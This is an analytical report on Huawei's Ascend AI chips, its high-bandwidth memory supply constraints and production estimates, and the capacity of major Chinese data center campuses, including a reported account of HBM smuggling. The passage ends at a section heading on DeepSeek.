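Huawei plans a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the arithmetic speed of the last. In September 2026 it brought the Ascend 960 forward, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

| Chip | Main use | H100e per chip | Date announced in 2025 | Latest date or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
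| Ascend 910C | Training and inference | 0.79 | On sale | Sold out in August 2026 |
| Ascend 950PR | Reading prompts, recommendations | 0.5 | Early 2026 | On sale in modest numbers |
| Ascend 950DT | Training, generating answers | 0.5 | Late 2026 | Volume supply in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Ascend 960 | Training and inference | 1.0 | Late 2027 | 960DT in early 2027, 960PR in the third quarter |
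| Ascend 970 | Training and inference | 2.0 | Late 2028 | 2028 |

The 910C appears faster than its successor only because its rating compares 16-bit speeds, at which it comes closer to the H100.

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, but different memory. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes both chips on a process called N+3, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce. Without access to the most advanced lithography machines, SMIC can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter. Taiwan's TSMC will fit about 224 million on the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

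Epoch AI expects the process behind the 970 to be only about 20 percent denser than N+3. To make the 970 four times as fast as the 950, Huawei would have to put more silicon into each package, using larger dies or more of them. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a failed package wastes everything inside it. For the 950, Huawei instead shrank the two dies from about 665 square millimeters each to about 400, probably to get more working chips from each wafer.

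Even if Huawei keeps to its schedule, the 970 will be the first Ascend chip to approach the peak speed of the B200, which Nvidia introduced four years earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the gap between the two companies' best chips will grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

### Inside a SuperPoD

An Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 160 cabinets, 128 for computing and 32 for network equipment. Each computing cabinet holds 64 chips. Sixteen of these cabinets make a pod of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

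Copper cables can carry enough data over short distances, but Xu said they can connect two cabinets at most. Ordinary optical links reach farther but fail too often. Huawei therefore redesigned its optical parts and built fault detection into the network, which can switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds. Xu said the delay between chips in different cabinets is 2.1 microseconds, compared with about 3 for existing technology.

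All the chips communicate through UnifiedBus, Huawei's own protocol. Nvidia uses NVLink inside a rack and a different network between racks. According to China Economic Net's summary of a September 2026 press session, Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip subsidiary HiSilicon, said that passing data between Nvidia's two networks takes microseconds, while the same step takes about 150 nanoseconds with UnifiedBus.

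Huawei advertises 2 terabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth for each chip and about 16 petabytes per second for the whole SuperPoD, which is the per-chip figure multiplied by 8,192. The 2 terabytes probably count traffic in both directions, so a chip can send about 1 terabyte per second.

The figure also does not account for congestion within the network. A message to a chip in another pod passes through several shared links, so 8,192 chips sending at once may get much less than 1 terabyte per second each. In Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, every GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others at the same time. Huawei's older 384-chip SuperPoD can do the same at 400 gigabytes per second per chip, but Epoch AI says Huawei cannot extend this to thousands of chips.

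A better measure would be bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can exchange data with the other half, but Huawei doesn't publish it for the SuperPoD. Xu said at the press session that Nvidia's bandwidth per GPU drops from 1.8 terabytes per second inside a rack to 200 gigabytes outside it, while Huawei's is up to 800 gigabytes per second between cabinets. That is at least four times Nvidia's figure. It is 40 percent of Huawei's advertised 2 terabytes per second if it counts both directions, or 80 percent of the one-way rate if it counts only one.

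### How many Ascend chips Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Logic dies don't seem to limit production. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Ascend would need at most 20,000 of them. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimeters. Even if only 50 of them worked, SMIC could make the three million dies needed for 1.5 million chips in roughly one month, using all its advanced capacity.

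Memory is much scarcer. Only two Chinese companies, CXMT and the smaller XMC, are starting to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI therefore based its count of each chip type on the memory available for it. The last column is that count multiplied by the chip's speed.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Chinese memory other than HBM | 379,000 |
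| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 880,000 |

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones and laptops. One reason is that in a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT can make LPDDR in large amounts. The 750,000-unit figure comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

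Epoch AI's 910C estimate starts with the roughly 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before US restrictions took effect at the end of 2024. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of them, or 10.4 million. A 910C uses eight 16-gigabyte stacks, but a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so each working chip takes ten. The older 910B takes half as many. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 1.5 million stacks for 300,000 910Bs and 6.1 million for 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

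These stacks are too small for the 950DT, which needs at least 24 gigabytes in each of its four memory positions. Its HBM has to come from CXMT and XMC, whose supply is enough for about 240,000 chips, or from more recent smuggling.

The total of 1.5 million matches Huawei's expectation, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The estimate of computing capacity may be slightly high, because Huawei's specification for the slower version of the 950PR is 0.8 PFLOPS instead of 1. If all 750,000 were the slower version, Huawei's total would fall to about 800,000 H100e.

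Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 23 million H100e. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and its average chip has less than a sixth of the computing power, so its output in H100e is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the share is 6 percent. All the Ascend chips made in 2026 would together have about 60 percent of the capacity now installed at Colossus 2.

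### Too few chips for one SuperCluster

The Atlas 950 SuperCluster needs 524,288 Ascend 950DT chips. In the model, Huawei has 320,000 in all of 2026, or 61 percent of that number. Each chip would also have less memory than Huawei announced, because Epoch AI assumes that the company will ship a 96-gigabyte version to stretch its supply. At the 144 gigabytes per chip announced in 2025, the same HBM would be enough for about 213,000 chips.

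Huawei couldn't easily fill the gap with the more plentiful 950PR, which reads memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The difference matters less for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic per byte moved, but Huawei markets the 950DT for training.

The 524,288 cards in the full SuperCluster would also cost almost $20 billion at Huawei's latest indicated price. That is about $74,000 per H100e for the cards alone, while Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100e as of June, including the buildings and power equipment. Huawei raised the indicated price of a 950DT card in September 2026 to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent higher than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which cites Reuters.

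### The outlook for 2027 and 2028

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out during 2026. Huawei would then be unable to make the 910C, which provides almost 40 percent of this year's computing capacity, and would depend on Chinese HBM, smuggling, or chips that don't need HBM.

Epoch AI modeled how many chips Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It used SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will process 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027, and 100,000 at the end of 2028, and assumed that turning a wafer into finished chips takes five months. It also assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's output would fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that XMC would make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei.

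Under these assumptions, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to roughly half a million in 2027, as implied by the wafer figures, and just under 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output also grows, to nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so Huawei's stays at around 1 percent of Nvidia's or less. A single Atlas 960 SuperCluster would use all of Huawei's 2028 production from Chinese HBM.

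These figures exclude chips with slower memory, like the 950PR. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of those a year, they would add about 380,000 H100e annually, bringing the total to roughly 0.9 million in 2027 and 1.4 million in 2028. Huawei's output would then be about the same in 2027 as in 2026. Its published plans through 2029 include no further chips with slower memory, though Epoch AI notes that a severe shortage could change those plans.

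Nvidia's lead over Huawei in computing capacity comes mostly from memory supply in 2026, and about equally from memory supply and chip speed in 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing capacity from each gigabyte, so the gap is almost 200 times. In 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much HBM and gets 9 times as much computing capacity from each gigabyte because its chips are so much faster, so the gap is about 100 times.

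Epoch AI made its projections before Huawei moved up the launch of the Ascend 960, but the earlier date may not add much computing capacity. The 960 has twice the arithmetic speed and twice the memory of the 950DT, so a given supply of HBM provides about the same computing capacity in either chip. Launching the 960 earlier would reduce the need for logic dies and packaging, which are less scarce than HBM.

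According to the Japanese site すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), Huawei has also designed its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and will present a paper on it at a chip conference in February 2027. A new design could raise speed or capacity, but Huawei would still need a manufacturer to make it in volume.

### Smuggled memory

Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output above these projections, but the amount smuggled is the least certain part of the model. Epoch AI estimated this amount from the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling HBM to China. It treated sales above the usual level as smuggling and converted that revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result a scenario and "highly speculative".

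More detailed reporting came out in November. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information, which found that Huawei had told some customers its Ascend 960DT would run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar both South Korean companies from selling this memory to China. Huawei has asked some customers to find the memory themselves.

One smuggler in the report owns a company that designs processors too weak for data centers. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach HBM to them. Because US rules classify such a package by its processor, it can go to Hong Kong as an ordinary low-performance chip. Couriers and commuters then carry the packages into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp in the process.

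The Information relied heavily on anonymous dealers and could not determine how much memory arrives this way. Samsung and SK Hynix told the publication they comply with export rules. But Huawei would be unlikely to ask its customers to look for memory if it had enough, so the report supports Epoch AI's view that HBM is the main limit on production.

A broker in Shenzhen said that the price of one unit of HBM3E, the type of memory used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, the new price is about $167 per gigabyte, 11 times the $15 that Epoch AI assumed. Distributors presumably receive less than the street price in China, but if they now charge much more than $15 per gigabyte, their extra revenue comes from less memory than Epoch AI estimated.

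Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could get from Chinese suppliers, it would make about 11 million H100e, or 11 percent of Nvidia's output. This would require more than $40 billion of memory at $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers implausible. At the broker's price, the same amount would cost more than $400 billion.

### Memory bandwidth

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic speed. Its 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100 but reads memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.35. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of the chips Huawei makes with Chinese HBM will be 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 3.2 percent in 2028, about three times the percentages for computing capacity.

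As with Amazon's Trainium2, this advantage helps more with answering users than with training, so H100e is still the more useful measure of a training cluster's size.

Epoch AI also found that the 950DT might match Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. Reuters' September price for the Ascend card is almost twice what Epoch AI assumed. If the B300 still costs about $40,000, it offers nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar and about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

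### Can better systems make up for weaker chips?

Yicai's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026) reports that Xu said only SuperPoDs and clusters could overcome the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing. Huawei doesn't claim that its chips match Nvidia's, but it argues that a better network cuts the time chips spend waiting for one another.

Xu calculated that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of the Nvidia system due in the second half of 2026. But the SuperPoD has 160 cabinets, while the Nvidia system fills two racks by Tom's Hardware's count. Seven Nvidia systems, in 14 racks, could therefore match the SuperPoD's computing power.

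Epoch AI considers large systems and networking arguably the area in which Huawei competes best. Huawei's large systems could suit "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many sub-networks and send each word to only a few of them. Spreading the sub-networks over more chips leaves each chip with less work. Huawei says that 96 percent of the resulting messages are only two bytes long, so the chips need links with short delays but not especially high bandwidth.

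In *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode at WAIC*, Zhang, Li and Zheng (2026) also wrote that large systems can compensate for weak chips. They cited SemiAnalysis's estimate that one Ascend has about a third of a Blackwell GPU's performance. That ratio fits the 910C but is too high for the 950DT.

One objection is that a larger system has more parts that can fail and uses more power, and Nvidia had trouble manufacturing even its 72-GPU racks. Another is that Nvidia is also enlarging its systems, with a 576-GPU version expected in 2028. The benefit of a large SuperPoD also depends on software that keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips.

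Huawei's software is a weakness. Its programming tools, CANN, are much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, and its own engineers couldn't complete a training run for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 words or word fragments per second per GPU with one program for running models and 9,228 with another, which shows how much software can affect performance.

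Huawei's software could improve quickly as Chinese developers use more Ascend chips and report what goes wrong. But a better network and better software can only bring a system closer to its peak speed. If Huawei's chips achieved twice the share of their peak speed that Nvidia's do, which nobody has shown, Nvidia's output in 2026 would be 13 times Huawei's instead of 26 times.

The network argument is stronger for a single cluster than for a whole country, because one customer with enough Ascend chips could train a large model on them even if China has far fewer chips in total than the US.

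### Other Chinese chip makers

Huawei is the largest Chinese designer of AI chips. Epoch AI assumes that it accounts for about 80 percent of the computing capacity Chinese companies make, which implies about 1.1 million H100e for all Chinese chips in 2026, including about 220,000 from companies other than Huawei. The total is rough because the 80 percent share is an assumption.

Other Chinese chip companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, are also increasing production, and they need the same scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei. China Economic Review reports that Cambricon has raised the indicated price of its next chip, tentatively called the 690, by 20 to 30 percent in two months, and that two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, have made similar increases. If these companies buy more HBM from CXMT, most of it will come out of Huawei's supply, so total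 Chinese chip production will change little.

Several of them sell large systems as well. The telecom company ZTE worked with several Chinese chip designers to develop one called Matrix, according to Zhang and colleagues. Developers who use chips from several companies have to adapt their programs to each company's chips. Gao Linli, a senior vice-president at the chip designer Moore Threads, said in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) that this costs too much, and called for code that runs on all Chinese hardware.

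### What had shipped by December 2026

Most of the large Ascend systems in use have the older 910C. According to TechNode, Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 384-chip SuperPoDs, up from about 300 a year earlier. If full, these contain at least 384,000 chips, or about 300,000 H100e, spread among many customers. Liang (2026) wrote in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out by August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200.

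Huawei also said in September that SuperPoDs with Ascend 950 chips had entered commercial use. But Xu told reporters at the same conference that those with the 950DT were still in testing and that volume supply would start at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. He expects Chinese developers to train many models on them from 2027, and said Huawei's supply would be the limit. The company sells very few abroad because it can't meet demand in China. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD that it planned to show in Shanghai in July had 1,024 chips (about 500 H100e), an eighth of the full size.

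On September 17, Huawei (2026) announced that an Atlas 950 SuperCluster with 256,000 chips was "already being deployed". Two weeks later, in its English summary of the press session, Huawei (2026) described it as being deployed and tested. The announcement does not include the customer or location. At full size, the cluster would have about 129,000 H100e, roughly the same as one of the eight buildings at Stargate Abilene.

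This cluster has about half as many chips as the SuperCluster announced in 2025. Liao said at the press session that about 200,000 chips was a conservative size for the power supply at a single Chinese site. He also said that systems of this size suit the models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters that he expects Chinese developers to train within two years. The shortage of 950DTs is probably also a reason for the smaller size. Filling the cluster would take 80 percent of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects for 2026, so either Huawei is giving most of its best chips to one project or much of the cluster will have to wait until 2027.

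Huawei has also shrunk its next-generation SuperPoD, the Atlas 960, from the 15,488 chips it announced in 2025 to 4,096 in the version it presented in September 2026. Experts cited in *中國輝達？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, attributed the 74 percent cut to limited production capacity and HBM. The change could also reflect the new design, in which 5,500 optical units close to the chips replace 40,000 separate modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. Huawei still plans to connect the smaller SuperPoDs into clusters of 512,000 chips, or up to a million with a different network layout, so the planned size of the largest SuperCluster hasn't changed.

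Even the 256,000-chip cluster would be large enough for a serious training run. At peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training computation in about 23 days, though a real run would take considerably longer.

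## The largest operating sites inside China: Ulanqab and Horinger

Huawei hasn't said where its 256,000-chip cluster is, so outsiders can't check how much of it exists. The evidence is better for two campuses in Inner Mongolia, where Epoch AI has followed construction building by building. The campus in Ulanqab, owned by VNET, a company that builds data centers and rents them out, has about 123,000 H100e. Huawei's own campus at Horinger, near the regional capital, Hohhot, has about 81,000. For comparison, Colossus 1 in Memphis reached 100,000 in September 2024.

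### VNET's campus at Ulanqab

Crews began clearing the land in March 2024. The table gives the stages in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, last updated in October 2026.

| Date | Buildings running | Capacity (H100e) | IT power (MW) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1 | 21,000 | 38 | Structure complete in April |
| November 2025 | 1, 2, 5 | 94,000 | 171 | Structures complete in August |
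| December 2025 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 123,000 | 221 | Structure complete in September |
| September 2027 (projected) | 1 to 9 | 388,000 | 700 | Pace of earlier buildings |

Epoch AI allowed three months after each building's completion to install the servers. Its log for Ulanqab has no record of water vapor or turning fans, which it used as signs of operation at Horinger, so the opening dates for Ulanqab are inferred from finished roofs and chillers.

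The current total could be too low. The newest satellite image is from May 2026, when Building 9 had all its chillers and lacked only a roof. At the pace of the earlier buildings, it would open by the end of 2026, but the projection adds all five remaining buildings at once in 2027. They average 96 megawatts each, so one more building would add roughly 53,000 H100e to the current total.

Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reported that the first phase of VNET's Ulanqab cluster had been running since October 2024. That phase can't be any of the buildings in the table, because none had a finished roof in February 2025. VNET may have counted an older building elsewhere in the city.

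### What the buildings contain

Epoch AI estimates that VNET's buildings hold Huawei's Ascend 910C. At about 0.76 H100e per chip, the campus would have around 162,000 of them.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip type. If the same 221 megawatts powered Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export rules, the campus would have about 42,000 H100e. With the Blackwell GPUs used at Stargate Abilene, it would have about 270,000.

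The customer is also uncertain. Epoch AI lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips but marks both as speculative. ByteDance has a presence in Ulanqab, but so do Alibaba, Huawei and the video company Kuaishou. VNET has described the campus as oriented toward large language models and said it handles training-related requests. These statements make the campus a plausible place to train a model, but they are weak evidence about which company could train one there.

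Some of the space may also be empty. At the end of September 2026, VNET had 1,127 megawatts in service across all its large-customer sites, and customers were using 797 of them, or 71 percent (Sean 2026, *GDS Q3 2026*). Epoch AI reduces its Horinger estimate for unused racks but describes no such reduction for Ulanqab. If 71 percent of VNET's Ulanqab campus were in use, it would have about 87,000 H100e, almost the same as Horinger. The share in use there is probably higher, because the four buildings have had about a year or more to fill and the company-wide figure includes newer ones.

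### Whether enough chips exist for the expansion

VNET's customer would need about 350,000 more 910Cs to go from 123,000 to 388,000 H100e. That is over half of the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated Huawei would make in 2025, and about 80 percent of the 430,000 that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Huawei will probably stop making the 910C once its foreign memory runs out, before most of the new buildings open.

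The buildings would then need a newer chip, probably the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects Building 6 at Horinger to open with 950DTs and add 37,000 H100e on 135 megawatts, or about 270 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 560 at Ulanqab. Part of the difference comes from Epoch AI rating the 910C by its 16-bit speed. But if VNET filled its remaining 479 megawatts with 950DTs at the Horinger ratio, they would add about 131,000 H100e instead of 265,000, bringing the finished campus to roughly 250,000.

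Even that would take about 270,000 of the chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 in all of 2026. Huawei also needs them for its own 256,000-chip cluster, and DeepSeek wants at least 160,000 for a site in Inner Mongolia, whose schedule depends on Huawei's production, according to TechNode (2026). Output should grow in 2027, so VNET's expansion could still happen. But the buildings will probably be ready before the chips, and 388,000 H100e by September 2027 looks optimistic.

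### Huawei's campus at Horinger

Huawei began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. Epoch AI excludes those in the North zone because they have very few cooling towers and probably hold ordinary servers.

| Date | Building opened | Total capacity (H100e) | Total IT power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 |
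| May 2026 | 4 | 41,000 | 87 |
| August 2026 | 5 | 81,000 | 170 |
| December 2026 (projected) | 2 | 104,000 | 216 |
| February 2028 (projected) | 6 | 141,000 | 351 |

Satellite images are fairly direct evidence that the first three are working. They show fans spinning on all three and vapor above Building 1's cooling towers. Crews had not started constructing Building 3 by August 2026.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses the cooling model to estimate that Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Multiplying by 0.76 to allow for empty racks gives the 216 megawatts in the table. For Building 6, Epoch AI started with the reported capacity of 100,000 accelerator cards and applied the same 0.76 multiplier.

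The estimate of which chips Horinger uses is based on what Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have 11 or 12 percent of them, and VNET's campus in Ulanqab would have another 18 percent. It is surprising that two campuses could hold nearly a third of Huawei's main training chips, but not implausible if ByteDance is the customer at Ulanqab.

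Cottier and Bye give a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100e for the 81,000 estimate. VNET's estimate of 123,000 falls inside that interval, so it is unclear which campus is larger.

Their main result was that Horinger had 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which Epoch AI then estimated at about 1.11 million H100e. Epoch AI's newer figure is 1.475 million, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5 percent and makes Colossus 2 about 18 times as large instead of 14. The interval for Horinger's capacity corresponds to a share of 2.4 to 9.6 percent. If Building 2 opens in December as expected, the share will return to 7 percent. VNET's campus has about 8 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.

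Horinger also differs from Colossus 2 in that it probably serves many customers and applications at once, though Huawei's documents describe servers built for training and running large models. At peak speed, Huawei's campus could repeat Grok 4's training computation in 36 days, and VNET's could do it in 24.

### Zhangbei, Envision and other candidates

Data centers with similar power can have very different computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that a campus in Hebei province has 169 megawatts of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but only 32,000 H100e. Part of the evidence that the campus is running is a satellite image from December 2025, which shows snow in some of the fan openings on two buildings. Working chillers give off warm air that melts snow, so the researchers concluded that the units with snow were idle and those without it were running. They assumed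 that Alibaba had finished upgrading the last three of the site's six buildings by early January.

Zhangbei's low figure comes from its chips, which Epoch AI believes are H20s. An H20 has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H200, so the campus would have more than 200,000 of them, roughly one in seven of the H20s that Chinese companies bought. But the H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk argues that it may be better than the H100 at answering users' questions. So although Zhangbei is a weak training cluster, it may be quite good for running finished models.

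Envision, a Chinese green technology company, opened a campus in Ulanqab on August 6, 2026, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Envision calls the 120,000-square-meter facility the world's largest single AI computing site. It says the building can run a million AI chips in parallel and deliver at least a million petaflops (10²¹ operations per second), according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026).

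Those figures describe what the building could hold. They imply one petaflops per chip, which is the 8-bit speed of an Ascend 950DT. Filled with that chip, the building would have about half a million H100e, a third of what Colossus 2 has now. Filling it would take two thirds of all the Ascend chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026. In late October, local authorities put the whole city's computing capacity at 190,000 petaflops, so most of Envision's floor must not have chips yet.

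Cottier and Bye published their study three months after Envision's opening. They searched China's main data center hubs, examined several leading candidates, and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger: VNET's campus and a Huawei site at Wuhu, in eastern China. A larger site could soon be operating, since Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has finished a one-gigawatt data center but switched on only part of it, according to Tom's Hardware.

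### What a Chinese gigawatt contains

Chinese announcements usually give gigawatts, racks or petaflops, which are hard to convert into AI computing capacity. The table shows how many H100e one gigawatt of IT power would support with different chips, using the ratios in Epoch AI's estimates for individual sites.

| Chip | Site the ratio comes from | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | Alibaba Zhangbei | 190,000 |
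| Ascend 950DT | Horinger, Building 6 (projected) | 270,000 |
| Ascend 910C | VNET Ulanqab | 560,000 |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Stargate Abilene | 1,240,000 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Cedar Rapids, second phase (projected) | 2,540,000 |

A gigawatt of 950DTs in China would have about a tenth of the computing capacity of a gigawatt of Rubin chips in the US, even if both sites were full.

Many Chinese sites are far from full. China Daily reported in August that Ulanqab had contracts for more than 5 million standard racks. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that by late October the city had built 720,000 racks and was running 460,000, only about 9 percent of the number contracted. Chinese statistics usually count a standard rack as 2.5 kilowatts, compared with 100 kilowatts for an AI rack, which would make the 460,000 racks equal to about 1.2 gigawatts. That fits Xinhua's report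 that the city's computing industry should use 9 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026, an average of about one gigawatt.

Some announced plans also extend well beyond 2028, such as VNET's 10-gigawatt plan, which includes the Ulanqab campus and runs to 2036. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) noted that many data centers in western China still do general computing and storage. Horinger's North zone may be an example.

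Official petaflop figures are a closer measure of AI capacity, but only if the number format is known. China had 788 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic in June 2025, Tao reported, and the research firm IDC projected 2,782 by 2028. An H100 performs about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so these figures equal roughly 800,000 and 2.8 million H100e. An earlier national target was 300 EFLOPS by 2025 in 32-bit arithmetic (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). That target can't be compared directly with the 788 EFLOPS, because an H100 is about 15 times slower in 32-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic.

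Local figures for computing capacity often omit the numerical format. Xinhua put Inner Mongolia's capacity at 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, almost four times what it was less than two years earlier. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, the whole region has about 370,000 H100e, a quarter of Colossus 2, and Ulanqab has about 190,000. VNET's campus would then account for nearly two thirds of Ulanqab's total, which is high but possible. If the figure were for 32-bit arithmetic, Ulanqab would have about 2.8 million H100e, which would need about 5 gigawatts of IT power. The city's data centers use about a fifth of that, so the figure is almost certainly for 16-bit arithmetic.

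On that reading, Ulanqab's data centers will use about as much electricity in 2026 as Colossus 2 would at the low end of normal operation, but have about 13 percent of its computing capacity.

### Cheap power, many sites and a national plan

China's advantage is in the parts of a data center that US developers have struggled to get. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China the leader in energy, and the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

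Electricity in Ulanqab costs 0.32 to 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, about 5 US cents. Outside air can cool the servers for nearly ten months a year, which reduces the power needed for chillers. Local officials told Xinhua that nearby land has room for about 10 gigawatts of wind and solar plants, which could generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, over three times what the city's data centers are expected to use in 2026. Some operators generate their own power. Centrin Data, for example, runs a 16-kilometer line from 300 megawatts of wind and solar plants to its data center, with batteries and the public grid to cover calm or dark hours, according to Zhang.

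Cheap electricity only partly compensates for weaker chips. VNET's campus needs 2.2 times as much IT power per H100e as Abilene, so electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour in Ulanqab costs about as much per unit of computing as electricity at 11 or 12 cents would in Texas. Electricity is also a small part of the total cost. At the local price, VNET's campus would use roughly $100 million of it a year, while Epoch AI estimates the capital cost at $8.4 billion, using the same cost per megawatt as for American sites. Chinese developers probably benefit more from getting a large supply of power without the delays that led SpaceXAI to bring in mobile turbines.

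Tao reported that provinces including Inner Mongolia also offered subsidies of up to 50 percent on power for large facilities that use domestic chips. Newer guidelines require data centers that receive government support to use only domestic chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way. These rules bring Huawei more customers but limit state-backed sites to the scarcest chips.

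China is building data centers quickly overall, but not obviously faster than the US at any one AI site. VNET began clearing its land a month after Amazon started at New Carlisle. By the end of 2025, VNET's site had 221 megawatts of IT power running and Amazon's had 626. The buildings in VNET's eastern group took about a year each from clearing to operation, but those in the western group are on course to take two. Horinger's buildings have also taken about two years on average from the start of the shell. China stands out for the number of sites under construction at once. In one development zone in Ulanqab, nearly 30,000 workers are building 22 computing projects. VNET alone delivered a record 404 megawatts across its sites in 2025 (VNET, 2026).

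Much of this follows "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a national plan the government launched in 2021 and 2022. The plan set up eight computing hubs and encourages companies to put data centers where land and renewable power are plentiful, then send the results to the crowded eastern cities. Ulanqab suits the plan particularly well because it is close to Beijing. Data travels between the two cities in less than 5 milliseconds, so data centers in Ulanqab can also respond to users quickly. China's economic planning agency, citing outside estimates, expects about 4 trillion yuan ($593 billion) of direct investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030, Global Times reported.

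The central government has told local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, and more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centers. Empty racks are therefore partly a result of policy. If chips became available, China could expand its AI capacity quickly because the buildings and power would already be in place.

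## DeepSeek's planned cluster and training on Chinese chips

DeepSeek, whose cheap but capable models rattled US markets in early 2025, is also counting on Ulanqab's land and power. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned about a gigawatt of data center capacity in the city. In September Bloomberg reported that the company would install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. By rated performance, 160,000 of these chips equal about 81,000 H100e, the same as Huawei's Horinger campus has today. DeepSeek reportedly wants to use them to answer users' questions and has no current plan to train models on them.

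### What DeepSeek has confirmed

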